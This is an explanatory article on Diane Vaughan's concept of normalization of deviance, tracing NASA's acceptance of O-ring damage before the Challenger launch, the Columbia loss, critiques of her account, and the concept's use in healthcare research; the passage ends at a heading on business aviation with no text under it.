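# Diane Vaughan's normalization of deviance: what it means, how it works and how it spread

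## What did Diane Vaughan mean by normalization of deviance?

In the sociology of organizations, normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which an organization comes to treat repeated departures from what it expected as normal and acceptable. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept to explain why NASA, the US space agency, launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 despite a flaw in the booster rockets that its engineers had known about for years. She set it out at length in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, enlarged edition 2015). The phrase is now also used in medicine, aviation, software and AI, often to describe people breaking their own safety rules, although Vaughan found that nobody at NASA had done so.

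### The accident and the Commission's explanation

Two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol made in segments, helped lift the shuttle off the ground. Where two segments met, a pair of rubber-like O-rings, a primary and a backup, had to keep the hot gas inside. At ignition, the gas pressure pushed the primary ring into the gap it was meant to seal, but it also flexed the joint and widened the gap, so the ring had only a fraction of a second to seal it. Cold made the rings stiffer and slower to seal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

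The temperature was 36°F on the morning of the launch, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The seals failed in the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster. Escaping gas burned into the shuttle's external fuel tank, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off. All seven people aboard died, including Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher.

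Thiokol's engineers had tried to stop the launch the night before. On a teleconference among 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida, they recommended against flying with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. After that flight, in January 1985, jet-black grease was found between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the primary seal. NASA's managers attacked the reasoning. Soot had also leaked past a seal on a flight in October 1985, at 75°F, so temperature did not obviously explain the damage, and when someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, said the recommendation appalled him, but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection.

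Thiokol's team then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued their case again. A senior vice president told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and at about eleven o'clock the company came back on the line and recommended launching. The people at the other two sites had not heard the engineers' continuing objections because the Utah line was on mute. The NASA officials with the final say never learned of the argument.

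The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, led by former attorney general William Rogers, reported in June 1986 that the decision to launch was flawed. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, against the views of its own engineers, "to accommodate a major customer", and that managers at Marshall tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them to their superiors. NASA also had a financial motive to fly more often, because Congress had underfunded the shuttle and the program depended on fees from satellite companies. All this suggested a familiar explanation, in which managers under schedule pressure had broken rules and withheld information.

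Scholars of corporate crime call the central figure in their field the amoral calculator. Vaughan described the model in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). Managers under competitive pressure weigh the gain from a violation against the penalties they expect, and break the law when the gain is larger. A famous illustration is an internal Ford memo about the Pinto, which compared the cost of correcting a flawed design with the cost of the expected deaths, at $200,000 a life. If NASA's managers had reasoned this way, the remedy would have been to punish them in order to deter future managers.

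### How Vaughan came to doubt it

Vaughan at first believed this. In 1983 she had published a theory of organizational misconduct in which competition for scarce resources pushes organizations to break rules, their structure gives them the opportunity, and regulators fail to deter them. She wanted a case from outside business to go with her others, and NASA looked ideal. As Vaughan recalled in *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she planned to write a single chapter.

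Vaughan's definition of misconduct required rule violations. The first volume of the Commission's report identified several, so she checked the three most controversial against NASA's own procedures. In the 13th month of the project, she found that all three actions had complied with the rules. "My hypothesis went into the trash can," she wrote. She now suspected that decisions which looked deviant to the Commission, the press and herself had looked like ordinary compliance to the people who made them. To test this, she had to set the launch aside temporarily and reconstruct every decision about the boosters from 1977 onwards.

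She could do this because the Commission had forced NASA to hand over its files. She worked from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents in the National Archives, transcripts of the public hearings, and engineering risk assessments for every shuttle launch, which she got through the Freedom of Information Act. She also had about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 per cent of those interviewees had never testified in public. She did not interview the five key NASA managers herself until 1992. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that people's accounts would be "distorted by retrospection" after such a public accident, and that she wanted to understand the documents of the time first.

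The Commission had worked under much tighter limits. The president gave it three months, and its members searched the database by keyword. They called only the seven working engineers who had opposed the launch, out of the 15 on the teleconference. Vaughan thinks this is why the Commission misread NASA's language.

At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had carried out the extra review a launch constraint required before a flight and had found grounds for an exception. In July 1985, after a flight on which a backup O-ring had eroded, NASA placed a launch constraint on the boosters. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row, following the procedure each time. On video of the hearings, Vaughan saw commissioners grow angry as they used "waive" as a verb, as if Mulloy had just ignored the constraint.

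That answers the charge of rule-breaking but not the Presidential Commission's other complaint, that no system required senior management to look at constraints and waivers, and that the two top officials in the launch chain did not know about either.

The phrase "acceptable risk" similarly misled the Commission. The physicist Richard Feynman, a Commission member, was astonished to find it on the boosters' pre-launch charts and said NASA was playing Russian roulette, flying again because it had got away with it last time. But the Commission had retrieved only the booster charts. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, throughout the programme, and then found a NASA document from 1981, before the first flight, titled "The Acceptable Risk Process". Its premise was that an experimental vehicle would carry some hazards however much work went into it, and that engineers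 had to decide before each launch whether the remaining ones were tolerable. On a chart, "acceptable risk" meant that the engineers had done the required analysis and was not a sign of bravado.

Some of Vaughan's corrections are stronger than others. The Commission reported that in 1977 a NASA engineer, Leon Ray, had called the booster design unacceptable. Vaughan found that Ray's memo called "no change" to the design unacceptable and listed possible fixes. The difference is smaller than she suggests, since a design that must change is presumably not acceptable as it stands. Her stronger evidence is that Ray later joined the team that put those fixes in place, and that before the teleconference both he and Boisjoly agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

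### What the term covers

In the strict sense, NASA normalized a technical deviation. Engineers had originally predicted no damage to the O-rings. When damage appeared, they treated it as a heightened risk, analysed it and concluded that it was tolerable. The damage they had accepted then became the standard for judging the next case. In the book's wording, repeated in University of Chicago Press' *The Normalization of Deviance*, the deviation "from performance predictions was redefined as an acceptable risk". People examined the warning signs each time by approved methods, and each time they accepted a wider range of damage. Vaughan said that engineers and managers together arrived at a view of their situation that let them "carry on as if nothing were wrong". She traced this to beliefs that built up inside the work group, to the demands of cost, schedule and procedure, and to an organizational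 structure that hid how serious the problem was.

The word "deviance" can mean three things here, and much of the later confusion comes from mixing them up. The first is an anomaly, a technical result that departs from expected performance, such as a scorched O-ring where engineers expected a clean one. NASA had many anomalies, and these are what it normalized. The second is conduct that outsiders judge deviant afterwards. After the accident in 1986, flying repeatedly with scorched seals looked reckless to the public and even to the people who had approved it, though they had thought it routine at the time. The third is a rule violation, an act that breaks a rule in force at the time. Vaughan found none in the decisions about the boosters. Her phrase connects the first two senses and does not include rule-breaking. Columbia Magazine's account, though sympathetic, explains the deviations at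 NASA as departures from "safety protocols", which confuses anomalies with rule violations.

This is why Vaughan classed the disaster as a mistake. Under the amoral calculator model, misconduct requires a knowing violation, and she found neither that nor any intent to do harm. By her account, the decision-makers believed the engineering analysis indicating that it was safe to fly. On the night before the launch, all but one of the contractor's engineers left the teleconference expecting further damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. Vaughan attributed the disaster to rule-following: "It was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster." People had followed the launch-decision procedures in a situation the procedures did not fit, and doing so had reassured them that their decision was right. In ASA Culture Section's *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018), she still called the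 launch decision "a fatal mistake".

Vaughan writes that people must answer for the harm they cause, even when it results from a mistake. But she disputes the idea that punishing them will prevent the next accident, because their successors will hold the same positions and face the same pressures.

Vaughan's claim that managers broke no rules is safest when limited to the launch decisions on the boosters. The Commission agreed that, "in a procedural sense", NASA had followed its Flight Readiness Review, the four-level review of engineering risk assessments before each launch. It is less clear whether managers also obeyed the rules about reporting problems upwards. Mulloy testified that the cold-weather question could be settled at his own level. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager two steps above him, said that programme requirements called for critical problems to come to him,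 and supposed that Marshall's managers had not thought this one significant enough. If so, the rule applied only when managers judged a problem serious, and years of accepting damage had already shaped that judgement, which rather supports Vaughan. But Aldrich also complained that reviews of the joint problem in the summer of 1985 had bypassed his office, which he thought went "against the documented reporting channels".

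Vaughan sent the manuscript to her interviewees at NASA and the contractor, who mostly accepted her account and made only minor corrections. Only Boisjoly, who had fought hardest against the launch, protested, saying, "You make us sound like puppets." The others' acceptance is some evidence that the account is accurate, though it is easy for people to accept an account that clears them of wrongdoing.

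Vaughan thinks the process extends beyond NASA, engineering and accidents. She suggests that it could explain how social work agencies come to overlook abuse in foster families and how partners miss the signs that a relationship is ending, and she calls the gradual acceptance of anomalies "part of all change". She also thinks it may explain real misconduct. Executives in a well-known price-fixing case in the electrical equipment industry knew they were breaking the law, but the practice was normal in their industry and they did not regard it as deviant. She suggests that even the Pinto memo may record people doing what their company considered good business. She has much less evidence for these proposals than for her account of the shuttle. At NASA she could follow nearly a decade of decisions through the paperwork, but for the other cases she relied mostly on other scholars' studies, few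 of which were designed to trace how decisions were made.

### The sentence people quote

The definition most widely attributed to Vaughan is worded quite differently from those above. It describes people in an organization who get so used to a deviant behaviour that they stop seeing it as deviant, even though "they far exceed their own rules for the elementary safety". A post on the discussion site MetaFilter, desjardins's *The Normalization of Deviance* (2015), quotes the sentence in connection with a plane crash. Patient Safety Learning's *Diane Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance* gives a nearly identical version for a healthcare readership. The source is most likely an interview Vaughan gave in 2008 to ConsultingNewsLine, a French website about consulting, and the phrase "the elementary safety" sounds more like a transcript or a translation than like her prose.

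As a description of Challenger, the sentence is wrong by Vaughan's own findings, because NASA's engineers departed from their predictions, not from the rules. It is easier to defend as a remark about organizations in general. Ten years before that interview, Vaughan had written that although NASA normalized technical anomalies, the same process might contribute to rule violations elsewhere. The sentence therefore fits an extension of the concept better than the original case. Anyone who learns the idea from it will look for broken rules, but at NASA in 1985, by her account, they would have found properly signed waivers.

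## How did NASA come to accept O-ring damage, and why did nobody stop it?

Vaughan found that NASA went through the same five steps each time an O-ring came back damaged. Engineers saw a sign of danger, usually a burnt ring in a booster recovered after a flight. NASA or Thiokol acknowledged it officially, for example by opening a problem report. Engineers reviewed the evidence, managers and engineers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. According to Vaughan, the first acceptance set a numerical standard, which became a precedent for judging new damage once the next mission returned safely.

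### The decisions from 1977 to 1986

The first bad sign came in a 1977 test, before the shuttle had flown. Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its engineers expected the pressure to close the joints more tightly, but the joints opened by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems, but Marshall's engineers disagreed. Leon Ray wrote two memos for his branch chief to sign, and in the second, from January 1979, he called Thiokol's view of the design "completely unacceptable". The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo. In 1980 NASA concluded that larger O-rings and thicker shims, the metal strips that tightened the joint, had made the design safe enough.

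On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded the primary O-ring in a field joint, a joint between booster segments that workers assembled at the launch site, to a depth of 0.053 inches. Thiokol investigated and blamed holes in the putty that shielded the rings, because the holes could focus the gas into a jet. But the Commission found that nobody raised the damage at any level of the next Flight Readiness Review, and that Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system in 1982. So NASA seems to have skipped the official steps in Vaughan's sequence the first time a ring eroded in flight.

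Tests had shown that the second O-ring might not seal once the joint had flexed. In December 1982 Marshall formally stopped counting that ring as a backup and reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. The joint no longer met a NASA requirement for backups, and managers waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Many of them still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

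The five steps are clearest in the response to the February 1984 flight. Engineers found a charred patch on a field-joint ring, about an inch long and 0.03 to 0.05 inches deep, and opened problem reports. Thiokol had calculated that a gas jet could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. At NASA's top-level review on 30 March, officials accepted the possibility of some erosion and approved the next flight, which launched on 6 April.

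The margin between 0.090 and 0.095 inches is 0.005 inches, or a little over five per cent. Mulloy, the booster manager, had told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the 0.053 inches lost in 1981 with the 0.125 inches missing from a ring that had still sealed in another test. When a questioner pointed out that the flight reviews had relied on 0.090 and 0.095, Mulloy agreed that the margin was about five per cent.

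Damage then became more common, partly because of a safety check. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to test for leaks. By early 1984, NASA had raised the pressure in the field joints from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch to make the test more reliable. The air blew holes in the putty. One of the first nine flights had field-joint damage, but after the change more than half did. Thiokol and Mulloy knew that the check could cause the damage, but they kept it because they wanted to be certain the primary ring could seal.

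After the cold launch of January 1985, engineers found soot behind the primary rings of two field joints and, for the first time, heat damage to a backup ring. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made the leak more likely and that the next flight might show the same. It called this "not desirable" but "acceptable". Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to the intermediate review. By the top-level review on 21 February, it had become a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. The chart justified the risk by the rings' short exposure to hot gas and by the backup ring, which NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier. It cited NASA's own March 1984 review as precedent.

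The worst damage occurred on a flight in April 1985, in a nozzle joint, where the booster case meets the nozzle. When Thiokol took the joint apart in June, it found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed, and that the backup had lost 0.032 inches. Thiokol had predicted a maximum loss of 0.090 inches, later revised to 0.070. Mulloy explained that the prediction assumed that the primary ring would seal. In response to the damage, he imposed the launch constraint of July 1985, but apparently only for the nozzle joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why the failure of the nozzle analysis had not cast doubt on the field-joint analysis as well. Mulloy answered that putty had hidden a ring that could not seal because the leak check was done at low pressure, and that NASA already checked the field joints at the higher pressure. NASA now had an explanation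 and a fix for the anomaly, and the flights continued.

Mulloy also said the constraint required his team to show at each review that the latest damage was "within our experience base" and that the earlier analysis still held. Every damaged ring that came back safely enlarged that base, and with it the range of damage that would pass the next review. The deepest erosion found in the field joints remained the 0.053 inches of 1981, but NASA came to accept damage in more places, on more flights and of new kinds, such as soot past a primary ring and erosion of a backup ring.

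The paperwork for the constraint was less orderly than Vaughan's account of signed waivers suggests. The Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any flight-review briefing. NASA also required launch constraints to be reported to the shuttle programme manager's level, and this one apparently was not. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger flew. Mulloy testified that this was a clerical error. Because of it, nobody raised the constraint at the final reviews, and there is no project signature waiving it for that flight. These lapses are hard to reconcile with a strict claim that NASA followed all its rules, even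 if nobody meant to break one.

### Three causes

Vaughan gives three causes for the pattern and thinks that no one of them would have been enough.

She calls the first the production of culture, meaning that the work group's repeated decisions built a shared belief that the risk was acceptable. The warnings were too mixed, weak or routine to challenge this belief. Some were mixed because, after the erosion of 1981, more than two years passed before another field joint showed any. Others were weak because they seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol, for example, described the cold of January 1985 as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. The warnings had become routine by the summer of 1985, when damage was so frequent that it looked like normal behaviour for the machine.

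Vaughan reads even the engineers' protests in this way. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's head of engineering that a failed field joint could bring "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan points out that "catastrophe" was an official failure category, which NASA applied to more than 700 of the shuttle's 60,000 parts. She argues that the memo's readers did not see it as the strong warning it now seems. She may be right about the readers, but Boisjoly also used words that were not official categories. He wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, and called the chance of a field joint holding in such a case a "jump ball".

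The second cause, the culture of production, made it seem reasonable to keep launching. Budget cuts by the White House and Congress had made efficiency the measure of the shuttle's success. Managers and engineers had both been trained to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety, and to respect rules and rank. A booster manager told Vaughan in 1992 that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on their joints, because a booster that sank was expensive. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said. In October 1985 Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a report on the team working on the seals with the word "HELP!" and complained that others were delaying the team "by every possible means".

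NASA did delay flights over safety concerns. The booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had once caused a two-month delay, and Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that NASA always stopped flying to repair clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. But NASA would not spend the time and money needed to fully analyze ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, such as the O-rings.

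Structural secrecy, the third cause, explains why nobody outside the work group stepped in. At the lowest level of the Flight Readiness Review, engineers argued for whole days over thick packets of charts. By the top level, the presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts and contradictory data were gone. The temperature warning was lost this way in February 1985. Senior officials relied on the project's own engineers for information, and so did the safety staff, whose numbers NASA had cut. Outside inspectors came too rarely to notice a slow change.

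Vaughan writes that everyone knew about the O-ring damage and that the question was how they understood the risk. The Commission's evidence suggests that fewer people knew. John Young, the chief astronaut, called it "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". NASA's chief engineer said he would have insisted on a redesign had he known in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup. But Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the erosion in August 1985. The Commission thought this should have been enough to require a repair before the next flight, but in the same briefing Thiokol and Marshall advised that it was safe to keep flying.

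### The teleconference

Vaughan studied the earlier decisions for years before she reconstructed what happened on the eve of the launch from every participant's account. She saw only then that the same three causes were involved.

Earlier decisions shaped the argument. Boisjoly's main chart came word for word from the August 1985 briefing, where it had been used to support continuing to fly. Mulloy relied on the reasoning NASA had adopted in 1982 for flying with a single working seal. In the private discussion at Thiokol, managers were reassured by the test in which an O-ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing.

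The demands of schedule and procedure affected what people thought they could say. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might keep NASA from flying until April. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that he had been able to say what he wanted and would never take away management's right to decide.

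Information was also lost, both while the line from Utah was muted and on its way up to William Lucas, Marshall's director. At five the next morning, he learned only that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the two sides had resolved it.

The data could have settled the question about temperature, but participants compared only the flights that had damage, which showed no clear pattern. The Commission later added the undamaged flights and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

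Boisjoly and Bob Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, both told the Commission that contractors normally had to prove a booster was ready to fly, but that night NASA made them prove it was not. "I should have detected that, but I did not," Lund said. Their testimony fits badly with Vaughan's phrase "conformity, not deviance". If they were right, the participants kept to the form of a flight review but reversed its most important rule, the burden of proof.

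### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, with its crew. About 82 seconds after launch, a large piece of insulating foam had broken off the external tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour, making a hole in it. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the wing's structure. Engineers had seen the strike on film and asked for satellite images of the damage, but managers turned them down. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) recalls that a few days after the accident the shuttle programme manager explained that foam had often hit the wings before and said, "We were comfortable with it."

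The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission and that NASA had repeatedly accepted this without a proper analysis. In both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, a known anomaly had a long history, safe returns had made it look harmless, and engineers' late concerns did not change the decision. The board traced both accidents to NASA's budget history, its organization and culture, and how it made decisions. These correspond closely to Vaughan's three causes.

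Vaughan thought the acceptance of damage was even more deeply rooted with Columbia than with Challenger, because NASA had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles from the start and treated it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia board also blamed an informal chain of command that worked "outside the organization's rules". Vaughan says this was the only item in the board's statement of organizational causes that did not apply to Challenger. Columbia is therefore a less pure example of a disaster that happened while people were following procedure.

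The Columbia accident board's report is not an independent test of Vaughan's theory. Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the board, read her book two weeks after the accident, and copies soon circulated among his staff. The draft chapters already used her terms when she arrived to help. She testified in April, joined the paid staff in the summer, persuaded the board to weigh the organizational causes equally, and wrote the chapter comparing the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Thirteen people went through that chapter line by line, but by her own account it kept all her original points.

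Some of the evidence does not depend on Vaughan. Foam had hit earlier flights regardless of what the board had read, and the programme manager made his or her remark before Vaughan had any part in the investigation. Vaughan had also warned in her 1996 book that NASA's organization would produce another accident. That warning is some evidence for her theory, though perhaps not much. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran as high as about 1 in 100, and that the higher figures came from working engineers. At those odds, almost any theory would have predicted a second loss if NASA flew for long enough.

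### Was the engineering sound?

Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette was part of a technical argument about what the O-ring damage could prove. Officials had noted that erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. He also criticized the formula that predicted the erosion. Thiokol's engineers had fitted it to scattered data, with some points twice as high as the curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising.

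Vaughan answers that nobody was playing roulette, because tests, calculations and past success had convinced the engineers that it was safe to fly. This is a good reply to a charge of recklessness, but the engineers' analysis was still flawed, since the nozzle O-ring of April 1985 eroded by nearly twice the predicted maximum. Feynman also did not quite accuse the officials of knowing better. He wrote that they "fooled themselves" and gave "apparently logical arguments to each other", which is close to Vaughan's own view.

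### Culture, choice and power

Boisjoly complained that Vaughan made the engineers "sound like puppets", as if they could not have acted differently. He had the same training and employer as the colleagues who gave way, and had accepted the same risk before, yet he and Arnold Thompson kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site in Florida, told Mulloy that he would not want to explain such a launch to a board of inquiry. Shared culture does not easily explain why these three resisted and others did not. In *System Effects*, Vaughan endorses the principle that structure strongly influences what people do without fully determining it, but that principle does not explain why these three resisted.

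A related objection, usually attributed to the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that Vaughan used culture to explain what power explains better. The last half-hour at Thiokol supports this. Four managers made the final decision after one of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and according to Boisjoly, nobody polled the engineers. Vaughan's best answer is that managers and engineers had agreed for years, and that the engineers who opposed this launch had written the earlier analyses in favour of flying. Even so, she later criticized the Presidential Commission for leaving out "the consequent power that managers wielded over engineers". Culture seems the better explanation of how the damage became acceptable between 1981 and 1985, but power seems to better explain how Thiokol's recommendation changed in one evening.

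### The problem of hindsight

Most of the shuttle parts that NASA labelled an "acceptable risk" never caused a disaster. Anyone who starts from an accident and works backwards will find a series of approvals that now look like mistakes. Vaughan worked forwards through the records to avoid this hindsight, but she still chose the boosters because they had failed.

A fairer test would include anomalies that NASA accepted and that did no harm. Feynman described one in the shuttle's main engines. NASA's original rule let an engine part fly for only half as long as two samples had run without failure. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades, NASA set the limit at the shortest running time that had produced a crack, and some argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure. Feynman thought this "closely analogous" to what happened with the boosters, yet all three engines worked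 perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

The Columbia investigators made a different comparison, with problems that NASA had stopped launches to fix despite the same pressures. This shows that the pressures did not always lead to acceptance, but not how an engineer could have told before the accident which accepted anomalies were dangerous. Because of this difficulty, some later writers have proposed checking each new case against the original standard instead of the latest exception.

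## How do medicine, aviation and industrial engineering use the idea?

In medicine, normalization of deviance usually means that staff have broken a safety rule so often that they no longer think of it as breaking a rule. The medical ethicist John Banja set out this version in detail in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (2010), and later writers on hospitals and software have relied on him. He defines a deviation as "a frank violation of an operational rule" or a departure from a rule or standard so large that it puts patients at unreasonable risk.

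### Banja's account of rule-breaking

Banja borrows three processes from Ashforth and Anand's research on corruption in companies. In institutionalization, newcomers see colleagues, often senior ones, treat the deviant behaviour as the normal way of working. A doctor told Banja about watching, as a student, a surgeon who accidentally touched his plastic face mask with an instrument. The surgeon froze for a few seconds while everyone stared, carried on operating, and did it again five minutes later. A nurse explained afterwards that it was "no big deal" because they would just load the patient with antibiotics. In socialization, the group uses rewards and punishments to draw the newcomer in. Through rationalization, staff convince themselves that the behaviour is acceptable and perhaps necessary. These processes explain how a habit spreads to new staff better than how it began.

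Banja also gives seven reasons why rule-breaking starts and lasts. Staff think a rule is stupid or inefficient. They may not know the rule or its purpose, or a colleague may have taught them the shortcut as if it were the rule. New technology and changing work disrupt old routines, so staff tape computer passwords to monitors. Some staff break a rule for the patient's sake. One phlebotomist kept tearing the fingertip off her glove because she could not feel a baby's vein through the latex and wanted to insert the needle only once. Others think a rule does not apply to them because they would never do what it is meant to prevent. Colleagues who see the violation are afraid to speak up. Finally, managers withhold or soften bad news when reporting to their superiors, perhaps to protect their own unit, and may not act against an offender who is hard to replace, such as the hospital's only neurosurgeon.

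A neonatal nurse gave Banja one example. Newborns need small doses, so nurses often had some of the drug left in the vial. To prevent theft, the hospital required a second nurse to come to the medication cart, watch the first one discard the remainder, and enter her own password. The nurses were busy, disliked interrupting each other, and resented the suggestion that they might steal drugs, so they shared their passwords. Each nurse entered a colleague's password when she got back to the cart, and the computer recorded the colleague as a witness even though she had not been there.

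Banja's most serious example comes from a negligence case in which he was an expert witness. A surgeon wanted an X-ray of a patient's abdomen and asked the anaesthesiologist to turn off the ventilator for a few seconds. The anaesthesiologist forgot to turn it back on, or thought he had. The alarms should have warned him, but someone had deliberately set them to a mode called "suspend indefinite". The patient fell into a vegetative state and died 11 days later. Banja says the staff had "possibly" found the beeping annoying, but he does not report how long the alarms had been off or whether the staff silenced them in other operations. The case shows how a disabled safeguard can make a slip fatal, but it is weaker evidence that any deviation had become normal.

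Banja wants hospitals to correct small departures from the rules before they become habits, and not to assume that an accident will never happen because it hasn't happened yet. He would train staff for uncomfortable conversations and suggest openings such as "I could be wrong here." A peer might approach someone about a minor violation, while a repeat offender might face a team that has rehearsed the meeting and includes the hospital's lawyer. He also wants hospitals to protect people who speak up and to keep monitoring whether staff follow the rules. Before blaming anyone, hospitals should ask whether the person knew the rule, whether a reasonable person might have broken it, and whether exhaustion or faulty equipment played a part. If most staff ignore a rule, the hospital should ask whether it needs that rule.

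### How this differs from Vaughan

Banja cites Vaughan repeatedly, but not *The Challenger Launch Decision*. He uses her 1999 review of research on mistakes, misconduct and disaster, and a 2004 chapter on risk and error. He also cites a 2005 conference paper on corruption by a "D. S. Vaughan", who may be someone else. The passage he quotes from the 1999 review lists "rule violations" among the things that build up before a disaster, so his emphasis on violations has some basis in her work. But he also lists Challenger among disasters preceded by years of "protocol violations", a view of Challenger that Vaughan disputes in her book.

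The nurses at the medication cart knowingly broke the rule and left a false record, whereas NASA's engineers recorded the O-ring damage, analysed it and got approval to fly. An auditor who compared the records with what people did would have caught the nurses, but NASA's records mostly matched what people there did. The nurses' deviation also stayed the same size, since each shared password broke the rule to the same extent, while NASA accepted a wider range of damage over time.

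Banja and Vaughan both describe how bad news gets weaker as it moves up an organization. Banja emphasizes supervisors who fear looking bad, whereas Vaughan's structural secrecy can happen without anyone hiding anything. Like the Presidential Commission, Banja is also troubled by the phrase "acceptable risk", which he thinks means either trusting that safeguards will work or deciding to live with a harm that has already happened.

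The remedies differ too. If staff knowingly break a good rule, it makes sense to enforce the rule and protect colleagues who object. Those measures would have helped much less in the Challenger case, where Boisjoly did speak up. Vaughan's explanation points instead to budgets, schedules and reporting lines.

Banja recognizes that poor staffing, training and equipment invite rule-breaking, but most of his advice is about monitoring and confronting people. Changing the equipment may sometimes be easier. He mentions that the story about shared passwords dates from before medication carts had fingerprint recognition, which would presumably have ended the sharing without any difficult conversations, though it would not have given the nurses more time.

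Banja's version is a fair extension of Vaughan's idea, and one she had suggested herself, but writers often treat it as the same as her original. *Out of this world* (2025), an article on what surgeons can learn from NASA, credits Vaughan with showing how risky "practices or behaviours" become normal, then gives the known erosion of the O-rings as the example.

### What the health research has measured

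Banja's examples show that rule-breaking can become routine in a hospital, but not how common it is or whether it grew. He also cites a 2005 study by Maxfield and colleagues of more than 1,700 health workers, who found it "between difficult and impossible" to confront colleagues about problems such as rule-breaking and incompetence. Such silence may help bad habits survive, but the study did not observe habits forming. In an interview, *Banja: Shortcuts and normalization of deviance* (2010), he mentioned a study in which about 17 per cent of anaesthesiologists removed blood-pressure or heart-monitor cables before the patient had woken up. That figure does not show how the shortcut became common.

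Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues interviewed 165 staff at three hospitals in two countries between 2014 and 2016 for *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* (2022). One senior leader described a clinician new to the hospital who found its process for obtaining blood for transfusion oddly loose. The clinician said that people there just accepted it after a while. This example is closer to Vaughan's sense than Banja's are, because the staff seem to have been following the hospital's own policy. The interviewees also generally found it easier to raise a fault in a system than a problem with someone's conduct. That is a problem for Banja's remedies, which depend on people confronting their colleagues. But the interviewees had volunteered, and the researchers relied on their recollections instead of following them over time.

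Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, found 33 papers on the subject in high-risk industries, 14 of them about healthcare. Most were conceptual or drew on existing material such as accident reports, and 21 used only secondary data. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 health papers, but only three discussed people getting used to risk, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries. This may mean that health writers think mainly about busy staff taking shortcuts, while engineers think about hazards that come to seem harmless. The difference may also reflect how the papers were sorted, because only one person coded them and the reviewers admit that some of it could be semantic. The reviewers also built a model from the papers but have not tested it.

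In the clearest measurement over time that Sedlar and colleagues describe, Dillon and colleagues counted the anomalies reported on NASA's shuttle missions and found that the number fell in the years before each of the two disasters. They think people had stopped reporting anomalies that had become familiar. That would fit Vaughan's account well, although the number could also have fallen because engineers had fixed some of the problems.

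More recent health papers have added ideas but no measurements. Wiig, Calderwood and O’Hara (2024), in *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, argue that patients and families can notice a decline that staff have stopped seeing. For example, families who complained about maternity care at Morecambe Bay in England were often told that theirs was an isolated case. The paper is an opinion piece, and its examples come from inquiries into known failures, so it has the same hindsight problem as the shuttle studies.

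Nikolic (2026), in *Adverse Moral Selection*, suggests that conscientious clinicians feel responsible for bad outcomes and eventually leave or become numb, while less troubled colleagues stay, gain seniority and set the standards. If so, a hospital that relies on people speaking up would be relying on those most likely to quit. Nikolic presents this as a prediction and proposes testing it by following clinical units for two to three years. Hospitals would need research like this to show a deviation becoming normal, rather than find one that already is.

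### Skipped checks in business aviation

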